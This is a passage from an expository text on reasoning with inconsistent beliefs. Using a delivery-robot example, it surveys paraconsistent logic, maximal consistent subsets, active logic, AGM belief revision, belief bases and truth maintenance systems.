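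A conclusion follows in this logic if it has the value "true" or "both" whenever all the premises do. This blocks explosion, because "the lift works" and "the lift does not work" can each have the value "both" while "the pharmacy is on fire" is "false", so the contradiction about the lift does not imply that the pharmacy is on fire.

The usual proof of explosion fails at its second step. The robot may still infer "the lift works or the pharmacy is on fire", because it has been told that the lift works. But it may no longer combine this with "the lift does not work" to infer that the pharmacy is on fire. That inference is safe only if no statement can be both true and false.

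But the robot also needs this rule for ordinary work. Without it, if the robot knows that the parcel is on the ground floor or the third floor, and that it isn't on the ground floor, it can't conclude that the parcel is on the third, because the logic has to allow for "the parcel is on the ground floor" being "both", even when no source has said so. If the robot reads "if A then B" as "not A or B", it also can't infer "the lift does not work" from the notice and the notice rule.

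Finding the value of a compound statement takes only one table look-up for each "not" or "and". The tables also keep the disagreement about the lift from affecting statements about anything else. But the value "both" doesn't determine whether the robot should take the lift, and the logic has no way to settle the matter.

### Reasoning from the consistent parts

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to keep classical logic and apply it only to consistent parts of what the agent believes. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection of the agent's beliefs to which it can't add another of its beliefs without creating an inconsistency. The robot's three beliefs about the lift have three such subsets:

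| Beliefs in the subset | Belief left out | What follows about the lift |
|---|---|---|
| The lift works; there is a notice | the notice rule | it works despite the notice |
| The lift works; the notice rule | there is a notice | it works and has no notice |
| There is a notice; the notice rule | the lift works | it does not work |

Under Rescher and Manor's cautious method, the robot accepts a conclusion only if it follows from every maximal consistent subset of its beliefs. It can't accept any of the three original beliefs, because each is missing from one subset and doesn't follow from the other two beliefs. It can accept only the much weaker statement that the lift works or there is a notice, because a broken lift with no notice is the only combination inconsistent with all three subsets.

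The robot can still use unrelated beliefs such as "the corridor is clear", and everything that follows from them, because they belong to all three subsets. It can also conclude again that the parcel is on the third floor, because all the rules of classical logic apply within each subset.

The method treats all beliefs alike, which is odd when the robot can see the notice. Anderson and colleagues mention that some researchers therefore work only with preferred subsets. If the robot must keep the belief "there is a notice", this rules out the second subset. The robot can then conclude that there is a notice, but it still can't tell whether the lift works.

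The method's results also depend on how the robot stores its beliefs. If it stores "the lift works and the corridor is clear" as a single belief, the subset that leaves out the claim about the lift also leaves out the claim about the corridor, so the robot no longer accepts that the corridor is clear.

The greatest difficulty for a resource-bounded agent is the amount of computation. Ten unrelated conflicts like the one about the lift produce 3^10, or 59,049, maximal consistent subsets, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. A program can avoid listing them all, but deciding whether a statement follows from every one of these subsets is Π₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as cautious reasoning in default logic. The problem is a special case of default logic, because if the robot turns each belief A into the default "accept A if that is consistent with what you accept", the extensions correspond exactly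 to the maximal consistent subsets.

### Active logic: reasoning in numbered steps

Belnap's logic and the subset method both define what follows from a fixed set of beliefs, however long the agent would need to work it out. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Donald Perlis and their colleagues at the University of Maryland instead developed a logic that describes an agent's beliefs after each step of reasoning, which they first called step-logic and later active logic. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) criticize other logics for studying only the "final tray" of conclusions that an agent would reach eventually, because a robot never reaches that point.

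The agent has a finite set of beliefs at each step. The next set comes from rules such as these, given here mostly in their 2008 form:

- **Clock.** From "it is now step i", infer "it is now step i + 1".
- **Observation.** Add whatever the agent perceives at step i + 1.
- **Modus ponens.** From A and "if A then B" at step i, infer B at step i + 1, unless the negation of either premise is also present.
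- **Contradiction.** From A and "not A" at step i, infer Contra(A, i) at step i + 1. This records that the agent believed both at step i.
- **Inheritance.** Carry a belief over from step i to step i + 1, unless its negation is also present at step i or the belief is about what time it is now.

According to the University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, a step should be very short, perhaps a tenth of a second. The agent's belief about the present time, written Now(i), changes at every step, so the agent can account for the time its own reasoning takes. If a ward needs a parcel by step 600 and it is now step 550, the robot can work out that it has 50 steps left for thinking and driving together.

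In active logic, the agent can also find out what it doesn't believe by looking through its present, finite set of beliefs, whereas in most logics, finding out that something doesn't follow from one's beliefs may require an endless search. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis apply this method to a problem from the AI researcher Robert Moore, in which a man reasons that he has no brother because he would know if he had one. At each step, the program checks whether "I have a brother" was among its beliefs one step earlier, and if it wasn't, the program concludes that it has no brother. It can't check the present step, because checking takes time and adds a new belief.

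The same kind of look-up lets the agent notice contradictions. It doesn't search for every possible conflict, only for a statement and its negation that are both present. At the lift, the rules produce the following steps:

| Step | Beliefs | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1); the lift works; there is a notice; if there is a notice, the lift does not work | the robot has just seen the notice |
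| 2 | Now(2); the three beliefs about the lift; the lift does not work | modus ponens has added the last belief |
| 3 | Now(3); there is a notice; if there is a notice, the lift does not work; Contra(the lift works, 2); the lift does not work | the robot has recorded the contradiction and inherited neither side, but modus ponens has derived one side again |
| 4 | Now(4); otherwise the same as step 3 | nothing else |

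The robot never concludes that the pharmacy is on fire, because none of its rules lets it infer that. But without having weighed the evidence, it ends up believing that the lift does not work. It holds this belief only because the premises for it were still in memory, whereas "the lift works" was an observation that nothing else supported.

If the robot had instead stored "I saw the lift working" and "if I saw it working, it works", modus ponens would derive both sides of the contradiction again at every step. The robot would keep recording new contradictions and make no progress.

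### Withdrawing trust from the premises

In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues propose that an agent store a justification for each derived belief, recording the beliefs it came from. When two beliefs contradict each other, the agent marks both as distrusted, along with every belief in their justifications. It does not use distrusted beliefs as premises or carry them over to later steps, and it drops any conclusion whose justifications all contain a distrusted belief.

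With these rules, the lift example changes from step 2 onwards:

1. At step 2, the robot derives "the lift does not work" and stores the notice and the notice rule as its justification.
2. At step 3, neither side of the contradiction remains. The notice and the rule are still present, but the robot has marked them as distrusted, so it can't use them to derive "the lift does not work" again.
3. At step 4, the notice and the rule have gone too. The robot has no belief about whether the lift works, but it has a record of the four statements it distrusts.

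The robot still believes that the corridor is clear. It also keeps any conclusion that has a second, independent justification. If it had two separate reasons to conclude that a parcel will arrive by noon, that the lift works and that a porter has promised to carry the parcel upstairs, it drops only the first reason and keeps the conclusion.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues state a recovery theorem for these rules. If the agent's observations eventually stop, and none of them is about distrust, then after some step the agent holds no distrusted beliefs and therefore no direct contradictions. This result can help after a burst of bad information, but a working robot never stops observing. The theorem also allows indirect contradictions to remain, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep many useful beliefs. An agent that has observed only P and "not P" ends up believing neither. In the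 lift example, the robot gives up its belief in a notice in front of its camera, although it regains that belief the next time it looks.

Searching justifications at every step could take a lot of computation. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues reply that everyday reasoning mostly uses short chains, because people keep checking their beliefs against the world, and that people rarely collect many proofs of the same thing. Someone who sees what looks like their truck in the car park believes it is theirs without going outside to try the key. This account of everyday reasoning is plausible for a delivery robot, but the paper doesn't test it with measurements. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues accept that it fails for mathematics, where chains are long, and for some scientific reasoning, where many independent results support the same hypothesis.

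A more basic disagreement is over whether a separate process should handle contradictions. Earlier systems used a separate program for this and paused ordinary reasoning while it ran. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis argue that resolving a conflict between beliefs about birds takes the same knowledge of birds as any other reasoning about them, so one process should do both. In active logic, the record of a contradiction is itself a belief, and the robot can reason about it while planning its next delivery.

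### What soundness means when the premises conflict

In classical logic, a rule is sound if its conclusion is true on every interpretation that makes its premises true. No interpretation makes contradictory premises true, so any rule that starts from a contradiction counts as sound, whatever its conclusion. Anderson and colleagues therefore needed another definition of soundness for active logic.

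Their 2008 proposal starts from the idea that a set of beliefs seems consistent to an agent until the agent notices that it is not. They represent this with an apperception function, which attaches a number to each occurrence of a simple statement. Occurrences with different numbers count as different statements. The robot's beliefs might become:

- the lift works¹
- there is a notice¹
- if there is a notice¹, the lift does not work²

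These can all be true together because "the lift works¹" and "the lift works²" can now have different truth values. The robot is like someone who has read about "the east lift" in one report and "lift E" in another without realizing they are the same lift. A suitable numbering always exists, because the function can give every occurrence a different number.

A statement about the world is a one-step active consequence of the agent's beliefs if some numbering makes the beliefs consistent and the statement follows classically from the numbered beliefs. Before drawing the conclusion, the agent sets aside every pair of beliefs that would directly contradict each other without the numbers. A rule is active-sound if its conclusion is a one-step active consequence of its premises.

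If the beliefs are consistent, the agent doesn't need to change any numbers, so every classically sound rule about the world is also active-sound. Explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything, is not active-sound, because a consistent set never implies a self-contradictory statement, however the agent numbers it. The agent may also soundly make an inference about time that classical logic doesn't allow: from "it is now step 5" it may infer, one step later, "it is not now step 5".

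The numbers also have to stay in place from one step to the next. In an earlier version, the agent removed them after each step, and Johan Hovold showed in a 2005 master's thesis at Lund University that this brought explosion back. In terms of the lift, his argument runs as follows:

1. The robot gives "there is a notice" a different number from the notice in the rule, so that the three beliefs are consistent. From "the lift works" it infers "if the lift does not work, the pharmacy is on fire". Classical logic allows this, because it counts an "if" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false.
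2. The robot removes the numbers. It then gives "the lift works" a different number, so that the beliefs are consistent again. From the notice and the rule it infers that the lift does not work, and from that and the new "if" statement it infers that the pharmacy is on fire.

Each step looks harmless because it uses only a consistent version of the beliefs, but the two steps rely on opposite sides of the contradiction.

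Keeping the numbers prevents this, but then the agent can infer almost nothing of interest, because every occurrence has its own number and "there is a notice¹" no longer matches "if there is a notice²". Anderson and colleagues suggest that a practical agent could still remove the numbers if it lacks the rule Hovold used in his first step. An agent with only the clock, contradiction, inheritance and modus ponens rules, and a rule for noting what it believes, would meet this condition. They leave open which larger sets of rules would be safe.

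The semantics also covers only a single agent, and its language for facts about the world is propositional, so it can't express a rule about all lifts. It assumes that the world does not change while the agent reasons. The agent's beliefs change from step to step, but the theory can't describe a lift that worked at 9:00 and broke down at 9:40, which is the most likely explanation of the notice. Anderson and colleagues say that dated facts would be easy to add. They leave for later the harder problem of how long an agent should keep inheriting a belief such as "it is raining", compared with one about the position of a mountain.

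### What people have built with active logic

The main implementation is a program called Alma. Anderson, Bhatia and colleagues explain in *Handling Uncertainty with Active Logic* (2001) that Alma keeps the entire history of its reasoning and names each statement, so that it can reason about a statement without believing it. When it finds a direct contradiction, it distrusts both sides and their consequences. Programmers can then add rules that reinstate one side. A companion program, Carne, runs slow calculations separately so that Alma can keep reasoning in the meantime.

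One application was a version of TRAINS, a dialogue system from Rochester that takes instructions about trains. A user might type "Send the Boston train to New York" when several trains are in Boston. The program assumes the user means a train now in Boston and chooses the first one that doesn't lead to a contradiction with its existing beliefs. If the user has said not to send the Northstar to New York, for example, the program tries another train. If the user rejects its choice, it withdraws the assumption and remembers the rejection. When no candidate is left, it asks for the train's name.

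Another application, from 1993, dealt with misunderstandings about names. A speaker mentions "Bush", meaning the 41st US president, and the listener thinks of his son, the 43rd. When the listener hears that Bush is married to Barbara, the listener's beliefs conflict. Neither speaker has said anything false, so the program has to separate its information about the father from its information about the son. The robot could face the same problem if two wings of the hospital each had an "east lift".

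Researchers have also used active logic to solve the Yale shooting problem and to plan against deadlines, where time spent planning reduces the time left to act. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe RABIT, a program loosely based on active logic. It moves relevant beliefs from a large long-term memory into a small working memory, and they report that it can handle inconsistent stores of tens of thousands of items.

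These projects show that active logic can run as a program and handle a range of small problems, but they are weaker evidence that it works better than other methods. The 2008 article refers to "significant practical success" with Alma but reports no trials, and the 2001 paper illustrates its claims with examples such as the train dialogue but gives no success rates or comparisons. The number of beliefs can also be a problem. An early version that derived only logical truths accumulated so many that it slowed down badly on a personal computer of the time. Later versions moved beliefs older than a fixed limit out of active memory into a log file.

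### What each method still lets the robot conclude

The methods give different answers even in a small case. Suppose the robot holds its three beliefs about the lift and also believes that the corridor is clear, that the parcel is on the ground floor or the third floor, and that the parcel is not on the ground floor. The last column assumes that the robot uses the rules for distrust and has finished withdrawing trust from the beliefs involved.

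| Conclusion | Classical logic | Belnap's logic | All maximal consistent subsets | Active logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift works | yes | yes | no | no |
| The lift does not work | yes | no | no | no |
| There is a notice | yes | yes | no | not until the robot looks again |
| The corridor is clear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The parcel is on the third floor | yes | no | yes | yes, one step later |
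| The pharmacy is on fire | yes | no | no | no |

Belnap's logic keeps everything the robot has been told but makes it a poor reasoner, even about the parcel. The subset method preserves the most reasoning about unrelated matters, but it may require more computation than a robot with many conflicts can manage. Active logic gives similar answers here with much less work because it checks only for direct contradictions, but its answers depend on timing. The robot would have said that the lift works before step 2, and it would still say so if it had never applied the notice rule.

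Active logic seems the most suitable of the three for a delivery robot, because it is the only one in which a contradiction prompts the agent to act. Once the robot has recorded the contradiction, it can plan to press the lift button, whereas if it only stores "both", it may go on avoiding the lift for weeks.

Anderson, Bhatia and colleagues make a related argument against relying on probabilities alone. A Bayesian network handles conflicting reports by adjusting its probabilities, so a broken sensor may slowly distort them. An agent that records each conflict can notice that the same camera was involved every time and conclude that the camera is faulty. Anderson and colleagues concede that a network could also record contradictions, but doubt that it could make much use of them. That doubt seems too strong, because a network can include the camera's reliability as an uncertain variable,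 though only if the designer foresaw that the camera might fail.

### When to leave a contradiction alone

Repairing a contradiction means finding out which belief is wrong, or choosing one to drop. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what the robot needs the answer for. Suppose the lift has an even chance of working, a trip to test it takes ten minutes, and avoiding it adds four minutes to each delivery that would otherwise use it. Testing saves an average of two minutes per delivery, so the trip saves time overall only if the robot expects more than five such deliveries before it would otherwise find out whether the lift works. If the robot will pass the lift this afternoon, it can wait and check then.

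Waiting is also better than guessing. If the robot drops "the lift works" just to restore consistency, and the notice turns out to be old, it has replaced a true belief with a false one and lost the contradiction that showed something needed checking. While it waits, it must keep both beliefs out of its plans, as active logic does. But if the next delivery is urgent blood that only the east lift can get to the ward in time, the robot has to settle the question now.

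Sometimes an agent should keep inconsistent beliefs permanently. In the preface paradox, an author believes each of a book's 300 statements and also believes that at least one of them is false. The author has no reason to give up any particular statement, and dropping the admission of error would make the beliefs consistent but less sensible. The cautious subset method handles this case badly because each of the 300 statements is missing from one maximal consistent subset. The author could no longer assert any of them and could say only that at most one is false.

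## Which beliefs should be given up, and what does the choice cost?

When the robot needs the east lift for an urgent delivery, it can no longer ignore the contradiction in its beliefs. It believes that the lift works, that there is a notice on it, and that a lift with a notice does not work. Dropping any one of these beliefs restores consistency, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop. The robot also has to find out what else depended on the belief it drops, such as its plan to use the lift and the arrival time it has given the ward.

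### Expansion, contraction and revision

The dominant theory of which beliefs to give up is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on the connection between belief change and "if" statements.

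AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every statement that follows from it. The agent can change K in three ways:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, gives up p and adds nothing.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Revision combines the other two operations. The agent gives up the negation of p, written ¬p, and then adds p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. This equation is called the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi.

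Before the robot reaches the lift, it believes that the lift works and that a lift with a notice does not. Together these imply that there is no notice, so its belief set contains that too. When the robot sees the notice, it must first give up the belief that there is none. Deleting only that belief isn't enough, because the other two still imply it, so the robot must also give up at least one of them.

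AGM doesn't specify which. Instead it lists postulates that any rational contraction should satisfy:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | if p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent no longer believes p |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs |
| Vacuity | if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Nothing changes if the agent did not believe p |
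| Extensionality | if p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores everything the agent lost |

Revision has six basic postulates as well. Closure and extensionality are the same as for contraction, and the other four are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new information |
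| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It gains nothing that simply adding p would not give it |
| Vacuity | if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it |
| Consistency | if p is consistent, so is K * p | Consistent information never leads to a contradiction |

### Partial meet contraction

A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply p but would if any other belief from K were added. There are usually several remainders. In partial meet contraction, the agent selects the remainders it considers best and keeps only the beliefs they all share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

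Suppose the robot also believes that the corridor is clear. Before it sees the notice, it considers only one world possible, in which the lift works, there is no notice and the corridor is clear. To give up "there is no notice", it has to readmit at least one world that has a notice, and each remainder corresponds to readmitting exactly one. Adding "there is a notice" then rules out the original world and leaves only the readmitted ones.

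| Worlds with a notice that the robot readmits | What it believes after adding the notice |
|---|---|
| lift broken, corridor clear | the lift is broken and the corridor is clear |
| lift working, corridor clear | the lift works and the corridor is clear |
| both of these | the corridor is clear |
| all four combinations of lift and corridor | nothing about the lift or the corridor |

The postulates allow all four results. If an agent always selects a single remainder, its beliefs describe just one possible world, so it ends up with an opinion on every question, even those it had never considered. If it always selects all the remainders, it loses its beliefs about the corridor after reading a notice on a lift. Sensible behaviour lies between these extremes and depends entirely on how the agent selects remainders.

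### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent rank its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. He suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power should rank higher, so an agent should usually keep a law of nature and give up a single observation.

The ranking, in which p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, has to satisfy five conditions:

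- **Transitivity.** If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- **Dominance.** If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because the agent can't give up q and keep p.
- **Conjunctiveness.** "p and q" is at least as entrenched as one of its halves, because giving it up means giving up p or q.
- **Minimality.** If K is consistent, the statements at the bottom are exactly those the agent does not believe.
- **Maximality.** Only logical truths are at the top.

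When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. If the agent can keep "p or q" after giving up p, it has a reason to believe q even if p is false.

Spohn's ranks for the lift provide such a ranking. A belief's entrenchment is the rank of its negation, or how surprising it would be if the belief were false. "There is no notice" has entrenchment 1. The notice rule has entrenchment 2, because a working lift with a notice has rank 2. "There is no notice or the notice rule holds" is equivalent to the rule itself, so it also has entrenchment 2 and the robot keeps the rule. "There is no notice or the lift works" has entrenchment 1, no higher than "there is no notice", so the robot gives up "the lift works". When it then adds "there is a notice", it concludes that the lift is broken.

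Contractions by entrenchment are exactly the partial meet contractions in which the agent selects remainders by a transitive preference. The theory therefore shows how a ranking determines which beliefs are given up, but it doesn't explain where the ranking comes from. The computer scientist Jon Doyle points out that people use many guidelines, such as preferring beliefs that are more specific, more recent, more probable or from a higher authority. Each guideline ranks only some beliefs, and different guidelines can conflict. A fixed ranking of statements also can't express a rule such as "change as few beliefs as possible", because the choice depends on how many beliefs each option would change.

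The success postulate for revision causes a different problem because it requires the agent to accept any new information. If a visitor tells the robot that the east lift works, the robot has to believe it, whatever the engineers said earlier. Semi-revision drops this requirement and lets the agent reject new information if it values the contradicted beliefs more. NARS avoids choosing between the new information and the old beliefs by merging the evidence on both sides.

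### The trouble with recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. It is meant to prevent the unnecessary loss of beliefs, and it often gives the right result. For example, someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there returns to her earlier beliefs. In the standard counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, and with it the beliefs about the son and the daughter. Later a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child, but recovery also restores the beliefs about the son and the daughter.

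This happens because recovery requires the reader to keep believing "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" after the contraction. That conditional was in the belief set because it follows logically from "she had a son", but the reader's only source for it was the novel. In a similar example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, then stops believing that he is a criminal at all, and then learns that he is a shoplifter. Recovery requires this person to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

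Makinson defended the postulate by arguing that such examples rely on information about which beliefs support which, and a plain belief set doesn't contain that information. This seems right, but the defence is limited, since readers and robots usually have some idea where their beliefs came from.

According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for belief sets that avoids recovery. In one alternative, severe withdrawal, an agent that gives up p keeps q only if q is more entrenched than p. Then, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them removes the other. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she can't give up the first belief without losing the second, or she can't give up the second without losing the first.

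### What AGM requires of the agent

Even a single belief has infinitely many logical consequences, so no robot can store a belief set in full. *Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (Wassermann, 1998) describes the AGM agent as a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. Levi addressed this problem by interpreting a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes. On this reading, AGM is a standard for judging an agent's beliefs, but the agent still needs a procedure for changing them.

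A program can store its beliefs as a finite set of yes-or-no statements and work out their consequences when needed. Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given statement follows from the revised beliefs. According to Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, the problem is complete for some class above NP for every method of revision and update that Eiter and Gottlob considered.

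The exact complexity class depends on how the method measures change. Dalal's method accepts the worlds that fit the new information and differ from the old beliefs in the fewest facts. With 1,000 facts, the robot can find that smallest number by asking whether 500 changes are enough, then 250 or 750, and so on, halving the range each time. This takes about ten questions, each an NP problem, and one more settles whether the conclusion follows. Problems that a computer can solve quickly with so few NP questions form the class Θ₂ᵖ, and Dalal's method is complete for it. Satoh's method, which looks for sets of changes that contain no smaller sufficient set, is Π₂ᵖ-complete, like cautious reasoning in default logic.

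Simple statements don't always make the computation easier. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) proves that Dalal's method remains Θ₂ᵖ-complete even when every statement is Horn and joins at most two simple facts or their negations. Eiter and Gottlob's one positive result is that the methods that compare possible worlds can answer quickly if everything is Horn and the new information is short.

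Gogic and colleagues point out that this advantage may not last beyond the first revision. Suppose the robot believes that both lifts work and learns that they don't both work. The closest worlds are those in which exactly one works. "The east lift works or the west lift works" is not a Horn statement, so the positive result no longer covers the robot's beliefs. Gogic and colleagues propose storing two Horn approximations instead. The weaker one contains only "the lifts don't both work", while the stronger one could be "the east lift works and the west lift doesn't" or the reverse. The robot can update both approximations in linear time if the new information is a single Horn statement. After many updates, however, they may be far from anything the robot has learned, or may have grown exponentially.

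These are again worst-case results. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that, for a wide range of belief-change operations, a program can process a whole sequence of changes with a polynomial number of consistency tests. These tests are often quick in practice, but the robot may have to make many of them.

### Belief bases

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a version of the theory that uses belief bases. A belief base contains only the statements that the agent holds independently, and its other beliefs are "merely derived" from them. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no separate reason to believe it. If they drop the first belief from their base, they automatically lose the second.

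Using a belief base solves the Cleopatra problem. The reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", and giving up "she had a child" removes both. Since "if she had a child, she had a son" was never in the base, later learning that she had a child brings back neither belief.

Belief bases also separate agents that AGM can distinguish only by giving them different selection rules. Suppose two robots both believe that the east and west lifts work. One has seen both lifts running, while the other has seen only the east lift running but knows that the lifts share a power supply and that each works exactly when the other does. Both robots then accept that the east lift is broken. The first still believes that the west lift works, but the second keeps its belief that each lift works exactly when the other does, and concludes that the west lift is broken too. The result depends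 on how each robot stores its beliefs, which can be a weakness in a method of reasoning but is an advantage here because the storage reflects the evidence.

A base also lets the agent add a new belief first, then look for any conflict and repair it. With belief sets, the agent would lose all its information at the first step if the new belief caused a contradiction, because the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every statement. There are many different inconsistent bases, so the agent can hold one without losing that information.

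A finite base also makes rankings more manageable. In *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, Nebel (1994) ranks the stored sentences rather than everything the agent accepts. But a finite base doesn't remove the computation needed to check consistency in classical logic.

Wassermann's framework accounts for the agent's limits more directly. It classifies beliefs by whether the agent represents them explicitly, whether they are currently active, and whether the agent has accepted them fully or only provisionally. The agent's operations change a belief's status. For example, a robot's maintenance log may contain an explicit belief about the lift that becomes active only when the robot plans a route. The belief "there is no notice" remains implied until the robot derives it. A new report can be provisional until the robot has compared it with its active beliefs.

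In later work, Wassermann applied classical revision only to the small part of the base relevant to the new information. Samir Chopra, Rohit Parikh and Wassermann then defined an approximate contraction whose running time grows with 2^s, where s is the number of facts the agent treats as relevant. The approximation gets closer to AGM as s grows, so the agent can trade accuracy for time.

### Truth maintenance

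AI researchers had been taking a different approach to the same problem. In 1979 Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoner and records the reasons for the reasoner's beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) gives a simplified account, in which the program stores justifications for each belief and labels the belief "in" if the reasoner currently holds it or "out" if it doesn't. A justification has an inlist and an outlist, and it is valid when everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. A belief is in exactly when it has a valid justification that doesn't depend, directly or indirectly, on the belief itself.

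The outlist does the same job as the consistency condition in Reiter's defaults. "The lift works" might have "the lift worked at 9:00" on its inlist and "the lift is out of order" on its outlist. "Out" doesn't mean false, so if "the lift works" is out, the robot doesn't necessarily believe that the lift is broken.

Suppose the robot plans a delivery at 9:10 and sees an out-of-order notice at 9:20:

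| Belief | Inlist | Outlist | 9:10 | 9:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift worked at 9:00 | none (observation) | none | in | in |
| The corridor is clear | none (observation) | none | in | in |
| There is a notice | none (observation at 9:20) | none | out | in |
| The lift is out of order | there is a notice | the notice is old | out | in |
| The lift works | the lift worked at 9:00 | the lift is out of order | in | out |
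| Use the east lift | the lift works | none | in | out |
| Arrive by 9:40 | use the east lift; the corridor is clear | none | in | out |
| Use the west lift | none | the lift works | out | in |

The relabelling follows the steps listed in the lecture notes *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*:

1. The robot adds a justification for "there is a notice".
2. The program collects that belief and everything that depends on it, directly or through other beliefs, and temporarily removes their labels.
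3. It looks for a valid justification for each belief on the list. "There is a notice" is in and "the notice is old" is out, so "the lift is out of order" comes in. That invalidates the only justification for "the lift works", which goes out and takes "use the east lift" and "arrive by 9:40" with it. "Use the west lift" comes in.
4. If a belief that the reasoner has marked as a contradiction is now in, the program calls a separate procedure to remove it.

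The program does not revisit "the corridor is clear", because its justification has not changed. If the robot later learns that the notice is old, the program restores the original plan by relabelling once more, without repeating the reasoning behind it.

Removing the labels first prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. The robot might infer "the engineers have finished" from "the lift works", and vice versa. If the program kept the old labels while it checked, it would retain both beliefs after the real evidence had gone, because each would support the other.

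Step 4 uses dependency-directed backtracking, which traces the justifications of the contradiction back to its assumptions, meaning beliefs that are in only because something on an outlist is out. It picks an assumption that does not rest on others and brings in something on its outlist. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates the wasted search this avoids with an artificial puzzle that has three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations. Always returning to the most recent choice after a failure takes 14, eight of them unnecessary. Stored justifications prevent nearly all of this waste, because the program can return to a choice that caused the failure and reuse earlier results.

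The program has no access to the meaning of the beliefs it labels, so the reasoner has to mark which ones are contradictions. If a contradiction depends on no assumptions, the program leaves it in. Doyle complains that many people wrongly describe the program as keeping beliefs consistent.

When no justification uses an outlist, relabelling at worst takes time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much less. With outlists, the typical system may need exponential time. There may also be more than one correct labelling, or none, just as a default theory can have several extensions or none.

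### Storing sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer found this inconvenient for troubleshooting electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several incompatible explanations of a fault. His system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows.

For the delivery, let A be the assumption that the lift is still as the robot saw it at 9:00, B that the notice is current, C that the corridor stays clear, and D that a porter keeps a promise to deliver the parcel by 9:40. The labels are:

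| Belief | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The lift works | {A} |
| The lift does not work | {B} |
| The parcel arrives by 9:40 | {A, C} and {D} |
| Contradiction | {A, B} |

The robot can now ask whether the parcel will arrive by 9:40 if the notice is current and the corridor is clear. The set {B, C} contains neither {A, C} nor {D}, so the robot has no reason to think it will. If the porter also keeps the promise, the set becomes {B, C, D}, which contains {D}, and the parcel should arrive. In each case the robot only checks whether one set contains another, and it doesn't have to relabel anything between cases. De Kleer calls the contradictory set {A, B} a nogood, and the robot ignores any combination of assumptions that contains it. The robot can still draw conclusions from A and from B separately, so the contradiction affects only beliefs that depend on both.

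There are 2^n combinations of n assumptions. The system stores only the smallest sufficient sets, but their number can still grow very quickly. If a route has ten stages and the robot can complete each stage in either of two ways, each with its own assumption, the belief that it will finish the route has 2^10, or 1,024, sets in its label. With thirty stages, it would have about a billion.

De Kleer acknowledges that his system suits tasks that require all the solutions and that making it look for fewer takes extra effort. Doyle's method therefore seems better for a robot that needs only one route to the ward, while de Kleer's could help an engineer's program that has to work out why the lift failed.

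### Contraction in linear time

In *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, Natasha Alechina, Mark Jago and Brian Logan showed that an agent can satisfy nearly all the AGM postulates with very little computation if its logic is weak enough. Their agent has a working memory of simple facts and their negations, plus a fixed list of rules of the form "if A₁, …, Aₙ, then B". For each belief, it keeps one list of the justifications that support the belief and another of those that use it as a premise.

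To give up a belief A, the agent does the following:

1. It deletes every justification in which A is a premise.
2. It goes through the justifications that support A. If one has no premises, because A was an observation or was there from the start, the agent deletes the justification. Otherwise it gives up the weakest premise by the same procedure.
3. It deletes A.

In this basic version, conclusions the agent drew from A stay in memory even if they have lost their only support. Another version also deletes those conclusions, and then whatever depended on them, as Doyle's system does.

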